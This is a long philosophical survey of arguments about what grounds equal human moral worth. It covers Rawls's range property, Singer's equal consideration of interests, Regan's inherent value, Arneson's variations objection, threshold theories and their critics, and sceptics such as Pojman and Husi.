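Williams's main complaint is that treating someone as a moral agent means holding him responsible for what he does, and we judge responsibility from evidence. We ask whether he knew what he was doing and how far he could control himself, and we answer in degrees. If people differ in every way that affects responsibility, Williams finds it empty to add that they are equal in a way nobody can observe. A Kantian could reply that courts judge how well someone used a capacity on one occasion, not whether he has it. That is true of a sane man who was drunk, but not of a man with advanced dementia, who has lost much of the capacity itself.

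Williams keeps something of Kant's idea of respect, which he calls looking at people from the human point of view. He describes a man who spends his life trying to build a machine that could never work. A historian of technology can class him simply as a failed inventor, but from the human point of view he is someone who *wanted* to be a successful one, and his years of effort matter. Williams thinks we owe everyone an attempt to see the world, and the labels others give them, as they do. This isn't always enough, because badly exploited people may come to see themselves as their exploiters do. So he adds that nobody may suppress or destroy other people's awareness of their own situation.

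This doesn't amount to equal worth, because a slaveholder could understand a slave's hopes in detail and still sell him. Williams admits that one could adopt the human point of view and favour a hierarchy, if the ranks understood each other and nobody had to use force. But he argues that such a hierarchy depends on people believing it is inevitable. Once they suspect that society taught them this belief, the hierarchy is in danger, and its defenders have to stop the suspicion from spreading. They then use compulsion and feel contempt for the people they said they understood.

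This explains well how a ranking that starts with goodwill can end in coercion. Lincoln had made a similar point about governments that kept people ignorant. But if people at the bottom learned everything about how the system worked and still accepted it, Williams would have no objection to the system here. He also leaves out, as special exceptions, people who are "mad or mentally defective", in the language of the time, the same people Binding and Hoche had proposed to kill.

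Williams also makes a point about merit by imagining a society whose warriors have always come from rich families. Reformers open the job to everyone through a test of strength, but the rich still win nearly every place because the poor are underfed. The rich say they exclude people for being weak, not for being poor. Williams replies that when we could cure a disadvantage, we should regard it as something done to a person, not as part of the person. Mill had made much the same argument about trees. Williams then asks whether we should treat inherited differences the same way.

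### Points inside a circle

Some philosophers thought equality needed no shared quality to support it. Isaiah Berlin argued in the 1950s that equal treatment requires no justification and unequal treatment does. If I divide a cake equally among ten people, I don't have to explain why, but any other division needs a special reason. Pojman (1991), in *A Critique of Contemporary Egalitarianism*, answers that believers in unequal worth think they have a reason, which is that people differ in worth. He is right that Berlin's presumption can't refute them, and at most it gives them the burden of proof.

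John Rawls, an American political philosopher, had raised a similar worry in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), remarking that even slave and caste societies could satisfy a rule of this kind. He wanted to base equality on something people actually have. He asks in the book which principles of justice people would agree on if they did not know their own class, talents or beliefs. In section 77 he says that all moral persons are entitled to be treated according to these principles.

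A moral person in this sense has two capacities. The first is to form and pursue a conception of the good, or a view of what is worth doing in life. The second is the capacity for a sense of justice, which Andersson, in *Distributive justice, social cooperation, and the basis of equality*, describes as an ability to understand and act on principles of justice, together with a normally effective desire to do so. People have these capacities to different degrees, so Rawls needs to explain how unequal capacities can make people equals.

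He does this with an example from geometry. In a circle with a radius of 1, a point 0.1 from the centre and a point 0.9 from the centre are in different places, but both are equally inside the circle. Rawls calls being inside the circle a range property. A thing has a range property if its position on some scale falls within certain limits, and everything within those limits has the property equally. He argues that being a moral person is also a range property, because anyone who has the two capacities to at least a minimum degree is a moral person, and nobody is more of one than anybody else. Someone with an unusually strong sense of justice may make a better judge, but is not entitled to more protection from the courts.

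Contrary to what many people had assumed, the example shows that equal status is logically compatible with unequal abilities. It does not show that we should care whether a point is inside the circle but not how close it is to the centre. Rawls says the conception of justice settles which range property counts. The philosopher D. A. Lloyd Thomas objected in 1979 that this gets things backwards, since people's equality was supposed to help justify the conception of justice. Later critics have developed the objection at length.

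A range property is not egalitarian in itself, since Aristotle's ranking also used a single line, between people who could deliberate and people who could not. Rawls differs mainly in where he draws the line and whom he believes it leaves out. He sets the minimum low enough to include "the overwhelming majority of mankind", and he counts the potential for the two capacities, which brings in children. He also writes that no race or recognised group lacks the capacity for a sense of justice, and that the scattered individuals who do lack it have suffered from bad luck or an unjust upbringing.

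Las Casas had likewise denied only that whole nations were natural slaves, which left rare individuals unprotected. Rawls says that being a moral person is enough to entitle someone to equal justice, but he leaves open whether it is necessary, so he does not conclude that people who are not moral persons have no claims. Andersson emphasises that Rawls offers a basis for equality only in distributive justice, which concerns fair terms of cooperation in a society, and not in morality as a whole.

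### Equal consideration of interests

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer thought it was a mistake to look for any such capacity. In *Animal Liberation* (1975), he argues that equality is a rule about how to treat people, not a description of them, and he quotes Jefferson's letter to Grégoire in support. The rule is to give equal weight to the similar interests of everyone our actions affect. Anyone who can suffer has an interest in not suffering, so equally bad pains count equally whether the sufferer is a genius, a baby or a pig.

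Singer's approach avoids Rawls's main difficulty. Reasoning badly doesn't make a person's toothache hurt less, so it is no reason to give her pain less weight. In the rescuer's choice between A and B, Singer would leave everybody's weight at 1 without requiring anyone to pass a test first.

But Singer gives equal weight to interests, not to persons. His *Practical Ethics* (1979) gives two examples. In the first, a doctor with two doses of morphine finds two earthquake victims, one in agony with a crushed leg and the other in slight pain from a gash in the thigh. Singer would give both doses to the victim with the crushed leg, because even the second dose would relieve more pain there than in the other patient. This resembles Vlastos's threatened man, who gets more because he needs more. In the second example, one victim has already lost a leg and is about to lose a toe from the remaining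 foot, while another is about to lose a leg, and the doctor can treat only one of them. Singer would save the leg, since losing a leg is worse than losing a toe, even though the victim who was already worse off then loses the toe as well and the gap between the two grows.

It could also favour people who get more out of life. Suppose Clara enjoys food, music and company twice as intensely as David does. If there is one concert ticket, Clara should have it, and she should have the next two as well unless she begins to tire of concerts. Singer can reply that most goods benefit us less the more of them we have, so spreading them out usually does more good. This helps David but doesn't give him an equal share. Suppose they are sharing 30 units of some good, and an extra unit benefits Clara by 2 divided by the number of units she has, and David by 1 divided by the number he has. The total benefit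 is greatest when these two values are equal, which gives Clara 20 units and David 10.

Singer gives Clara's and David's interests equal weight, so David can't complain that his count for less. Pojman goes further and argues that if an Aristotle's goals are worthier than those of someone less intelligent, equal consideration of interests is compatible with ranking people. This criticism applies better to Rashdall than to Singer, who compares interests by how much they matter to the beings who have them rather than by how noble they are. But the problem of Clara and David remains even if nobody's enjoyments are nobler than anyone else's.

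Killing raises another difficulty. R. G. Frey (1984), in *Utility and Rights*, describes a common complaint that classical utilitarianism, which measures well-being by pleasure, treats people as receptacles for it. Killing someone would reduce the pleasure in the world, but creating another person with an equally pleasant life would make up for the loss. Apart from the effects on others, such as grief and fear, nothing wrong would then have happened. The theory counts everyone equally but still treats people as replaceable, which is what Kant meant by having a price. Singer tries to avoid this result for self-aware beings who want to go on living, because a replacement does not satisfy the dead person's wish. But this answer gives less protection to humans who lack that awareness.

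### Inherent value and natural slavery

Tom Regan, an American philosopher, wrote *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) partly to replace the idea that people and animals are receptacles for experiences. He compared that idea to valuing the liquid in a cup, whether sweet or bitter, but not the cup. He argued that individuals have inherent value, separate from the value of their experiences and from their usefulness to anybody, and that nobody may therefore harm them merely to produce better results overall.

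Regan attributes this value to every "subject-of-a-life", a being that has beliefs, desires, memories, feelings and a sense of its own future, can act to get what it wants, and has a life that can go well or badly for it. He thinks that normal mammals aged a year or more clearly qualify, so the class includes nearly all humans and many animals. He claims that they all have inherent value equally, and that being a subject-of-a-life does not come in degrees.

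This last step is open to the same doubt as Rawls's circle, because memory and a sense of the future come in degrees. Mcbride (2017), in *Moral Equality*, calls Regan's step a "binary property move", which replaces a property that varies with one that a being either has or lacks. Regan also accepts that death can be a greater loss for one being than for another, even when both have equal inherent value. If a lifeboat carrying four people and a dog could hold only four of them, he would throw the dog overboard, because he thinks death takes more from a human than from a dog. He says he would sacrifice a million dogs if necessary.

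Regan also argues that all who have inherent value have it equally. If people had more or less of it depending on their intelligence, artistic talent or other excellences, those with less could justly be made to serve those with more, as Aristotle thought natural slaves should serve their masters. Regan finds it plainly unjust to force people into service because they have fewer talents, since nobody deserves to be born with fewer.

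If grading does lead to slavery, this is a good argument, because we have much better reason to believe that slavery is wrong than that talented people are worth more. Nietzsche would accept the slavery and keep the ranking, but that doesn't give the rest of us a reason to do the same.

The weak point is the claim that grading people's worth leads to slavery. Suppose that enslaving a man would reduce his well-being by 100 units and raise his owner's by 20. If we decide only by adding up weighted gains and losses, we would choose slavery when the slave's weight is below 0.2. At a weight of 0.9, his loss counts for 90, far more than the owner's gain. And if slavery brought 120 units to a whole city, we would choose it even with everyone's weight at 1, just as we would choose to conscript Abe the rower. A right not to be enslaved would rule this out, and the graded view is compatible with such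 a right.

Regan could fairly reply that lower worth must make *some* difference if the idea is to have any point, and a defender of the graded view should say what the difference is. The defender might say that rescuers should save the more talented of two drowning swimmers, or that the less talented person's rights can be overridden more easily in an emergency. Many people would find either answer repugnant, which counts against the view, but neither amounts to slavery. Regan's argument therefore refutes a graded view that lets superior people use inferior ones, but it shows at most that a milder view, which gives everyone the same right not to serve, is unattractive.

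Refuting the view that inherent value comes in degrees would not show that anyone has it. Regan treats inherent value as a postulate and argues that it makes better sense of our considered moral beliefs than its rivals do. One of those beliefs is that people's rights do not depend on their talents. Someone who doubts that belief will find the postulate less persuasive.

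## The objection that human capacities vary, 1999 to 2026

Rawls and Regan both tried to base equality on a property that a being either has or lacks. In 1999 Arneson argued that nobody had yet found such a property that could justify equality, and philosophers have been responding to him since.

### Arneson's dilemma

Most people think that killing a human being is worse than killing a rabbit. Arneson doubts that being human is enough to explain why. If we met aliens that looked like green slime but could reason and make plans, we would owe them respect. Moral worth seems to depend on some mental capacity that they would share with us, such as the ability to act on reasons. But appealing to any such capacity creates problems.

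1. Humans have a higher moral status than other animals because they have more of some mental capacity.
2. Humans differ from one another in how much of this capacity they have.
3. If having more of it gives humans a higher status than animals, having more of it should give some humans a higher status than others.
4. Humans are therefore unequal in moral status.

Singer rejects the first step. If we had to give either a child a toothache or a young rat a slightly worse one, he would have us give the toothache to the child. Someone who finds this absurd can keep the first step and accept the conclusion, giving up human equality. Anyone unwilling to do either must explain why differences in capacity matter so much between humans and animals but not at all among humans. Arneson calls finding this explanation the Singer Problem. Philosophers now usually call the argument itself the variations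 objection.

In *A Defense of Basic Equality*, Lipshitz (2018) presents the objection through a story about a city called Knowersville. Its philosophers have found the property that moral status depends on, and its psychologists have devised a perfectly reliable test for it, which fits on a cheap chip that anyone can wear. Professor Rush proposes giving people with higher scores more votes, better schools and priority in rescues. If the government has to violate somebody's rights to carry out an indispensable programme, Rush wants it to choose the people with the lowest scores. The citizens feel uneasy but can't find the mistake, so they adopt the proposal.

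Even if the scores are accurate, the extra votes need a separate argument, because having greater moral worth does not give someone a right to rule. Priority in rescue follows more directly from greater worth.

Ignorance of one another's capacities can't be our only reason for treating people as equals. Arneson considers treating equality as a practical rule, which we follow because we measure capacities badly and let prejudice distort the results. That reason would not apply in Knowersville, where nobody measures badly. Arneson himself also points out that American law promises equal protection to people with advanced dementia, although there is little doubt that they have lost much of their capacity.

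### Three people and a line

Suppose we could measure the capacity on a scale from 0 to 100, and that Ann has 40, Ben 60 and Cora 95. A proportional theory gives each person a weight equal to her capacity divided by 100. A threshold theory gives full status, a weight of 1, to everyone with at least 50. It could treat people below 50 in various ways, but we will assume it gives them their proportional weight.

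| Person | Capacity | Weight with a threshold of 50 | Weight in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 40 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Ben | 60 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Cora | 95 | 1 | 0.95 |

If a rescuer can give 9 units of benefit to Ben or 6 to Cora, the threshold theory favours Ben by 9 to 6, while the proportional theory favours Cora by 5.7 to 5.4.

The threshold theory makes Ben and Cora equals, but it gives great moral weight to the 20 points between Ann and Ben and none to the 35 points between Ben and Cora. Arneson asks what mistake someone would be making if they claimed that the gap between the most perceptive saints and the most brutish villains matters as much as the gap between beings who just fall short of being persons and beings who just qualify.

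A defender of the threshold has to explain both why the line falls at 50 and why differences above it do not count. If we moved the line to 65, Ben would lose his full status, and if we moved it to 35, Ann would gain hers. We could answer either question without answering the other. If 50 were the point at which a being first understands what it is to wrong somebody, that would be a good reason to put the line there. But Cora understands this much better than Ben, and we would still have no reason to ignore that difference. Floris (2023) explains in *Contingency, arbitrariness, and the basis of moral equality* that the position of the line settles who has the status of a person, but not whether those who have it are equals.

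Arneson illustrates the problem about differences with a theory that bases moral status on height and makes everyone over six feet tall a first-class citizen. The theory is coherent, but if being taller is better, a man of seven feet can fairly ask why he doesn't outrank a man just over six feet.

The analogy works because this theory assumes that taller is better. Other height limits don't assume this. A fairground sets a minimum height for its roller coaster because the safety bar won't hold smaller children, and a very tall man has no more right to ride than a boy who just reaches the mark. The rule's purpose explains both where the line falls and why extra height is irrelevant. Thresholds are therefore not suspicious in general, but defenders of equality need to find something that explains why moral status requires a certain level of capacity and does not increase above it.

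### The search for an all-or-nothing property

If nobody could have more of some important property than anybody else, there would be no threshold to set and no differences to ignore. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed that persons are distinguished by having second-order volitions, or desires about which of their own desires should move them to act. A smoker who craves a cigarette but wants the craving not to control him has such a volition.

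Arneson tests the proposal by imagining two subspecies of deer that differ in only one way. When deer of one subspecies are in heat, they briefly feel revulsion at their desire to graze and wish it would stop. They don't reason about the feeling, and it has no further effects. Only these deer have second-order volitions, but it would be silly to call them persons and give them a far higher status than the others. Arneson also imagines beings on a distant planet who reason well about what is good and almost always act on their conclusions. Their desires give them no trouble, so they never form desires about those desires. Frankfurt would have to deny that these beings are persons, but Arneson thinks they probably are.

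Kantians may prefer the capacity to set oneself an end. A child who can set only simple ends still sets them, so this too looks like something one either has or lacks. Arneson replies by imagining a creature that sets itself one end a decade, "lunch, now", and does this three times in its life. It has the capacity, but we wouldn't think of it as a person. The ability to choose sensible ends at a reasonable pace while weighing complicated considerations is closer to what impresses us in persons, and people have more or less of it.

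A Kantian could instead base equal worth on doing what one *believes* to be right, rather than on judging well. Arneson doubts that this is always valuable, since a man whose conscience is always wrong will do less harm if he is too weak to follow it. People also differ in strength of will because of their genes and upbringing, and Arneson expects that they differ even in their ability to try. His examples suggest that few mental properties are both all-or-nothing and substantial enough to support full moral status.

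In *Mental-Threshold Egalitarianism*, Ebert (2018) tentatively suggests that the capacity for phenomenal consciousness may break this pattern. A creature has this capacity if there is something it is like to be that creature. The capacity is clearly important, since without it there is no pain or pleasure. But mice presumably have it too, so Ebert's proposal would make humans equal to mice as well as to one another.

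Friberg-Fernros bases equal worth on the mere existence of a human individual, which excludes mice, and combines this with the view that each of us is a human animal. Existence does not come in degrees, so everyone who exists has this basis equally. But existing as a human may not matter enough to support equal worth, and this basis would also exclude the green slime. Robert Nozick had suggested in 1983 that each species might be entitled to favour its own members. Arneson replies that a permission is too weak, because equal status requires a duty. If favouring one's own species were a duty, morality would have to forbid a kind-hearted Martian to save ten ordinary humans instead of one Martian with dementia.

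Some sceptics reject any all-or-nothing property as the basis of equality, because they hold that equality must rest on something that *can* vary among humans but in fact does not. This requirement has some appeal. Two runners who finish together are equal in speed because one of them could have been faster, whereas it would be odd to call two husbands "equally married". Lipshitz's *Binary Properties as the Basis of Equality* (2024) concludes that various ways of supporting the requirement all fail. That seems right. If two people may vote because both are citizens, it doesn't matter that neither could have been more of a citizen than the other. But anyone who bases equality on an all-or-nothing property still has to name one that is important enough and that belongs to the right beings.

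A property can also seem all-or-nothing but depend on others that vary. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* (2025) compares autonomy, the ability to make one's own choices, with freezing. Water is either frozen or not, and chemistry explains why it freezes at a particular temperature. Autonomy depends on memory, understanding and other abilities that vary continuously, but we have no comparable theory of how much of each a creature needs to have any autonomy at all. Kirby thinks defenders of range properties make a more basic mistake by confusing two kinds of all-or-nothing property that can be defined from a varying one. In his view, their approach fails once we separate the two.

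### Luck above the line and below it

Rawls thought we should ignore differences above the threshold because they are a matter of luck. He called a greater capacity for a sense of justice "a natural asset like any other", such as a good singing voice. Christiano (2014) considers two responses for someone who accepts that people differ in rational capacity. The first is to say that people are equal in one kind of status and unequal in another. The second is to treat differences above the threshold as differences in natural talent, which don't affect anyone's status but call for some redistribution. On the second view, Cora's extra 35 points would not give her higher standing than Ben, and might give Ben a claim to some help. Christiano leans towards the second response but finds neither entirely satisfactory.

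Floris objects that luck also affects who is above the line. Cora did nothing to deserve a capacity of 95 instead of Ben's 60, but Ben did nothing to deserve 60 instead of Ann's 40. If luck makes a difference in capacity irrelevant to status, Ann should have the same status as Ben. If it doesn't, Cora may outrank him.

One could answer that being a person is less accidental than being an able one. Ben could easily have had a capacity of 55 or 65, but much more would have had to go differently for him to fall below the threshold of 50. Floris replies that this justifies giving personhood more weight than ability, but doesn't justify ignoring ability. People also differ in how accidental their personhood is. If two babies both grow up to become persons, but a severe cognitive disability made this very unlikely for one of them, her personhood is more accidental than the other's, and the two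 would be unequal again.

Christiano suggests instead that crossing the line changes a being's nature, while a change above it does not. Floris asks us to imagine Sara, who can reflect on a wide range of moral questions and plan her life in detail. If she had been born with barely enough ability to pass the line, it is far from obvious that she would still have been Sara. Growing children are also a problem for Christiano's answer, because they pass the line gradually and their parents don't find that a being of a different nature has replaced their child.

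Luck alone can't explain why we should count the difference between Ann and Ben but not the difference between Ben and Cora. The argument needs an independent reason for counting one and not the other.

### Fair cooperation

Andersson applies Rawls's range property only to distributive justice, where he finds a reason why the capacity for a sense of justice brings someone under the principles. Cooperation of the kind Rawls had in mind depends on public rules that the participants understand and accept. To take part, a person must be able to understand and follow the rules, and so to give others justice in return for theirs.

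It also removes the pressure to rank people who meet the threshold. Arneson's critique is strongest against the view that a capacity gives us status because it is *valuable*, since more of a valuable thing is normally better. Andersson says only that people need the capacity to take part, without appealing to its value, much as chess players must be able to follow the rules but a grandmaster gets no more moves than a beginner.

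Andersson acknowledges that this doesn't yet prove that the participants are equals, because the same principles might apply to everybody even if the ablest people had a greater say in choosing them. So he brings back the argument from luck in a more careful form. It seems unfair to let undeserved advantages determine people's standing, and we should presume that they don't unless there is a good explanation for why they should. There is such an explanation for the line, because people below it can't take part in the practice, but it doesn't support ranking the people above the line.

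This is a good answer to Floris's complaint, because it gives a reason for treating the two cases of luck differently. Andersson concedes that somebody might still explain why better participants deserve a higher standing, though he thinks it unlikely. He also considers the worry that we dislike ranking people by luck only because we already believe they are equals. He replies that many people also object to letting the accident of birth decide how rich someone will be, and that this objection rests on a general view about luck, which they can apply to moral standing as well.

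The philosopher Christie Hartley has objected to tying cooperation so closely to a sense of justice. She argues that a man with a severe mental disability may respond to his family and contribute to their life together without understanding any public rules. Andersson agrees that this is cooperation but says it belongs to a different practice, which needs its own principles. He also accepts that people who can't join in productive work may be owed help as a matter of justice, under other principles.

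The solution is narrow in scope. Killing, torture and forced sterilization are wrong for reasons that have little to do with fair shares in a joint enterprise. Even if Ben and Cora have equal claims to what their society produces, it doesn't follow that killing Ben is as bad as killing Cora. Andersson accepts this limit and says that a similar defence of equality across all of morality would be highly implausible.

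### Attitudes that ignore differences

Ian Carter looks to respect for a reason to disregard differences in capacity. In *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (2011), he argues that respecting someone as a person means treating him as opaque, which involves declining to assess how able an agent he is. We have to check whether he has the minimum capacity for choice and responsibility, but once we know that he does, we owe him what Carter calls opacity respect. An official who issues a passport may check an applicant's age and nationality, but she should not grade his reasoning.

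This rule answers the question about differences because anyone who claims that Cora deserves more respect than Ben has to compare their capacities, and the comparison is itself disrespectful to both of them. The rule does not presuppose that they are equals, since a person can find it humiliating to have a stranger assess his mind even if he has no view about his rank. Carter (2021), in *Basic Equality Revisited*, adds that ignoring the underlying differences does not mean denying that they exist. He holds that people construct status socially and ought to make it depend only on passing the minimum.

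Bennett applies the idea to coercion in *Intrusive Intervention and Opacity Respect*, where he argues that a state fails to respect offenders if it forces treatments on them that act directly on the brain. One could accept this and still let the state imprison them, since imprisonment does not require anyone to assess or alter an offender's mind. Opacity respect therefore counts against only some methods of coercion.

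Knowersville is a problem for Carter's account. Measuring everyone may have been a grave wrong, but suppose the citizens have done it and now know the scores. Carter can tell them to ignore the scores, as a judge tells a jury to ignore evidence that the police obtained illegally. But the evidence may still be true, and a juror may suspect that it bears on the verdict. Professor Rush will say that the scores show what people are worth, and that a duty not to look at the scores is no evidence about people's worth. Carter's best reply is that no such worth underlies the status we owe one another. That may be correct, but it comes close to giving up the idea that people have equal worth and keeping only the duty to treat them as equals.

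Other critics think Carter's rule forbids too much. Gabriel Wollner points out that we often have to examine people's weaknesses to help them, and he considers a duty to help more important than a duty not to look. Floris adds that opacity is the wrong attitude towards children, because parents and teachers must know what a child can and cannot do. Christopher Nathan worries that the account would rule out many everyday judgments about other people's abilities. In *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy* (2019), Carter answers Nathan by distinguishing two versions of the view. One applies only to relations between the state and its citizens. The other requires individuals to treat one another's *basic* capacities for agency as opaque, and the state to ignore certain other capacities too. An employer could then test a programmer's coding ability, though the state might have to ignore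 that ability.

Floris thinks Carter is right to base equality on an attitude that we owe to persons, even if opacity is the wrong one. He argues that equality must rest on such an attitude, and that the attitude must give us a reason to disregard differences above the line. It has to be a fitting response to whatever gives people moral status, as praise is to a person who deserves it. It must also be important enough to support a principle as central as equality, which rules out indifference. Finally, it must not presuppose equality, so we can't say that we should respect people equally because they are equals.

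These are sensible requirements, but Floris does not name an attitude that meets them. His example of praise suggests that one will be hard to find. Praise is a fitting response to good conduct, and we give more of it to people who have behaved better. Fittingness alone therefore doesn't explain why a response should stay the same when what it responds to increases.

*The problem of equal moral status* (2022) traces the whole puzzle to a premise about value that philosophers seldom state. The premise is that whenever a valuable property calls for some response, every difference in the amount of the property is a reason for a corresponding difference in the response. Christiano comes close to stating it when he writes that "if we value the capacity then we must value the greater capacity even more". The article argues that the premise is false as a general claim about value and false about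 rational beings in particular.

There seem to be counterexamples. A museum guard stops visitors from touching any of the paintings because all of them are valuable. He does not guard a great Vermeer more strictly than a merely good one. If the premise were true, he would be making a mistake, but he doesn't seem to be.

But if the museum caught fire and the guard could carry out only one painting, he would choose the better one. The same value requires a uniform response in one situation and a graded response in another. Not interfering with people may be like obeying the rule against touching, and deciding whom to save like choosing a painting in the fire. An egalitarian needs to show that rescue should be uniform as well. Showing that *some* differences in value don't matter to how we should respond is enough to refute the premise, but establishing equality requires showing that the differences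 between persons are among them. The case for equality therefore depends on the positive account of how to value a rational being.

### Several capacities and a whole life

Most of the replies so far treat status as depending on one capacity or a small set. In *One Another's Equals* (2017), Jeremy Waldron considers several together, including ordinary reasoning, moral agency, the ability to direct one's own life, and the capacity for love. He thinks of them as working together over a whole life, from infancy to old age, rather than as a score someone has on a particular day. Cora's capacity may be 95 at thirty and much lower at three or ninety, but all these stages belong to the same life.

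Waldron keeps the idea of a range property but illustrates it with the borders of a state instead of Rawls's circle. Hoboken, just across the river from Manhattan, is as much in New Jersey as any town in the middle of the state. In his view, we still consider variations within the range when we blame someone or choose a doctor, but we set them aside when we ask who has basic rights. He calls this movement of attention between the range and its details "scintillation".

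Considering several capacities makes it harder to rank people. If Cora reasons better than Ben but Ben is more loving, there may be no fact about which of them has more of what matters. Considering a whole life also explains why a person has the same status when asleep, feverish or three years old.

However, some people do better than others in every respect. Suppose that Dora reasons as well as Cora, loves as deeply as Ben, and does both for longer. Considering more capacities gives her more ways to be ahead. Arneson had anticipated this in 1999, when he asked whether feelings such as sympathy and friendliness might support equality better than intellect does. He answered that he falls short of the world's Mother Teresas in affection, just as he falls short of its Einsteins in intellect. Where neither of two people comes out ahead, they may be impossible to compare rather than equal.

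New Jersey's border is also easier to justify than a threshold for personhood, because legislatures and courts need to know where their authority ends. That need is a reason to treat Hoboken like the rest of the state. Waldron's account of shifting attention describes what egalitarians do when they disregard people's differences, but an opponent will ask why they should disregard them.

### Whether the line can bear so much weight

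Most defenders of a threshold admit that they can't say exactly where it falls, but reply that its vagueness is not a flaw. Arneson pictures it as a thick line, with a grey area between beings who are clearly persons and those who clearly are not. Vagueness makes the contrast between 49 and 51 less embarrassing, but it gives us no reason to treat Ben and Cora alike.

*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* argues that vagueness does not solve the problem of where to draw the line either. The article compares the threshold to a minimum voting age. Three is clearly too young and thirty clearly too old, and we might narrow the doubtful range to the years between 16 and 21. But that range also has edges, and we can ask why it begins where it does and not slightly lower. Vagueness is harmless when a parent lets a child play outside until dark, because little depends on the exact minute,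 but a great deal depends on whether a creature has the status of a person.

The article concludes that any threshold is arbitrary, and that crossing an arbitrary line should not make a large difference. Its example uses a scale like the one above, with a threshold of 5, a dolphin at 4, a three-year-old child at 6 and an adult at 10. If we have no good reason to put the line at 5 instead of 4 or 6, the child's interests may count somewhat more than the dolphin's but not vastly more. The adult could count vastly more than the dolphin, but only because the adult is much further from the line, and in that case the adult must also count more than the child. So if all persons are equal, none has a vastly higher status than a dolphin. The article keeps the equality of persons, gives up their great superiority over animals, and infers that we may not harm dolphins or apes for entertainment or modest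 medical improvements.

The conclusion depends on where actual creatures fall on the scale. If no animal scored above 2 and no person below 9, nobody would be near the line, and persons could be equal to one another and far above every animal. The argument therefore has more force for apes and dolphins than for hens, and the article allows a much larger gap between an adult and a mouse. But if some animals come close to some persons, we can't keep all of the common view, and we face a choice much like the one Arneson described.

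The replies address two different questions. Only Andersson both offers an answer to each and specifies which capacity matters, though he limits his answer to fair cooperation.

| Reply | Why does the line fall there? | Why do differences above it not count? |
|---|---|---|
| Lipshitz, on all-or-nothing properties | A suitable property would need no line | There would be no differences |
| Andersson | People above it can understand and keep shared rules | They are undeserved, and taking part does not depend on them |
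| Carter | No exact answer, because the minimum is vague | Respect forbids us to look at them |
| Floris | Left open | An attitude that we owe to persons must exclude them |
| *The problem of equal moral status* | Not its main question | More of a valuable property need not call for more of the response |
| Waldron | A partial answer, from the capacities that make up a human life | A partial answer, from looking at the whole range and a whole life |
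| *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* | No good answer exists, so crossing the line should matter less | Left open |

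## Doubters of equal worth, and defences without a shared property, 1991 to 2026

Most replies to Arneson are attempts to repair the idea that people are equals because of something they share. Some philosophers think the idea can't be repaired and that we should stop believing in equal worth. Others still believe in equal worth but no longer look for anything that everyone has equally.

### Flowers without roots

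Louis Pojman, an American philosopher, argued in papers of 1991, 1992 and 1997 that equal worth is a religious idea that secular philosophers have kept without its religious basis. He compared them to children who break flowers off at the stem and try to replant them without the roots. Believers could explain equal worth by saying that God made everyone in his image. The Universal Declaration left God out and, in Pojman's view, offered no other basis for equal worth.

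Where a belief came from doesn't settle whether it is true, so Pojman also has to show that the secular arguments fail. He finds that several philosophers offer hardly any argument. Kai Nielsen describes his belief in equality as a commitment that nobody can prove. Joel Feinberg says that "human worth" names no property, and that we express an attitude of respect when we attribute it to everyone. He adds that a world with equal rights is less dangerous and more civilised, and that we should turn our backs on a sceptic who is still unconvinced. Pojman answers that even if treating people as equals made the world safer, this would not show that they are equals. He compares Feinberg's argument to Plato's noble lie, a story meant to keep a city stable, though Plato's story taught people that they were unequal.

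Thomas Nagel offers more of an argument. He says that each of us can't help thinking our own suffering matters, and not only to us. But nothing singles any of us out from an impersonal standpoint, so everyone's suffering must matter equally. Pojman replies that he values himself for his health, discipline, intelligence and moral character, not as something that can suffer. He thinks he would have no value if he lost enough of these qualities, so he sees no contradiction in failing to value a rapist, a senile man or a child with a severe cognitive disability.

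This reply confuses self-esteem with mattering. A man who despises himself still has a reason to want an anaesthetic at the dentist's, because his low opinion of himself doesn't make the drill hurt less. Pojman is more convincing when he points out that Nagel's principle gives equal value to equal amounts of happiness or suffering, not to persons. If A could gain 10 units of pleasure by killing B and C, who would have had only 8 between them, the principle alone would justify the killings.

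Pojman also criticises Vlastos, whose Martian visitor could not see why people of unequal merit should have equal rights. In 1991 he counted Vlastos among the philosophers who assume equality, and said Vlastos used the analogy of a family to illustrate the assumption. Parents may love a lazy child as much as a hard-working one, but Pojman thinks a purely secular account of evolution gives us no reason to regard humanity as a family. If we are products of blind chance, humanity has no parent, so he believes the comparison makes sense only if God is the father. *If Equality, then God* (2018), a blog post on the 1997 chapter, describes a Martian who meets Smith, a lazy drunk, and Jones, who is decent and works hard. The Martian can accept that the two men are equally human and still conclude that they are not of equal worth.

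Steinhoff found Pojman's criticism of Vlastos convincing and wrote in 2019 that no egalitarian had even tried to answer it. A partial answer is that Smith's laziness is a fact about his merit, and the Martian needs a further reason to think that it also lowers his worth. But Vlastos has no argument to show that it doesn't. If the Martian knows only that Smith and Jones are human and differ in merit, he should suspend judgment about their worth. This conclusion is weaker than Vlastos wanted, but it also does not go as far as Pojman's claim that the visible differences between people are good evidence against equality.

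### What the doubters would put in its place

Stan Husi, a philosopher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, published *Why We (Almost Certainly) Are Not Moral Equals* in 2017. The university's *Are we truly equal?* sets out his argument as four conditions that equality would have to meet.

1. Moral status depends on something significant. Everyone is more than an inch tall, but nobody's worth could depend on that.
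2. Everyone has this thing in the same amount.
3. No similar quality that people have in different amounts also affects their status.
4. If status depends on passing a threshold, no higher threshold matters too.

Husi thinks philosophers usually stop after the second condition. Even if everyone were equally rational, for example, philosophers would still have to show that differences in intelligence don't count. Pojman had already raised the fourth problem when he asked why Rawls needed only one threshold and not five or six.

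Husi was answering his former teacher George Sher, who holds that we are equals because each of us is equally a centre of consciousness. Husi objects that people's inner lives differ in ways that seem to matter, including their capacity for empathy. He remarks that everyone whose bank account isn't empty is equally a person with some money, but that this is little comfort to someone with two cents.

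The "almost certainly" in his title reflects how unlikely a universal tie would be. Seven billion people make about 24.5 quintillion pairs, and if worth depended on even one quality that varies by small degrees, every pair would have to match. This is a good objection to anyone who expects varying qualities to balance out. But adult citizens each have one vote even though they differ, because the rule is designed to ignore most of their differences. Egalitarians need a similar reason for ignoring differences between people when assessing worth. A good general reason could rule out many qualities at once, so egalitarians would not have to examine each one separately, though Husi's third condition might suggest that they must.

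Husi denies that his conclusion excuses discrimination. He rejects white supremacy because race is unrelated to anything that might matter to moral status, so it fails his first condition. This answers a racist, but not someone who ranks people by intelligence or virtue. To protect those whom such a person ranks low, Husi relies on certain rights that he accepts everyone has simply as a person. He denies only the further claim that all persons are moral equals.

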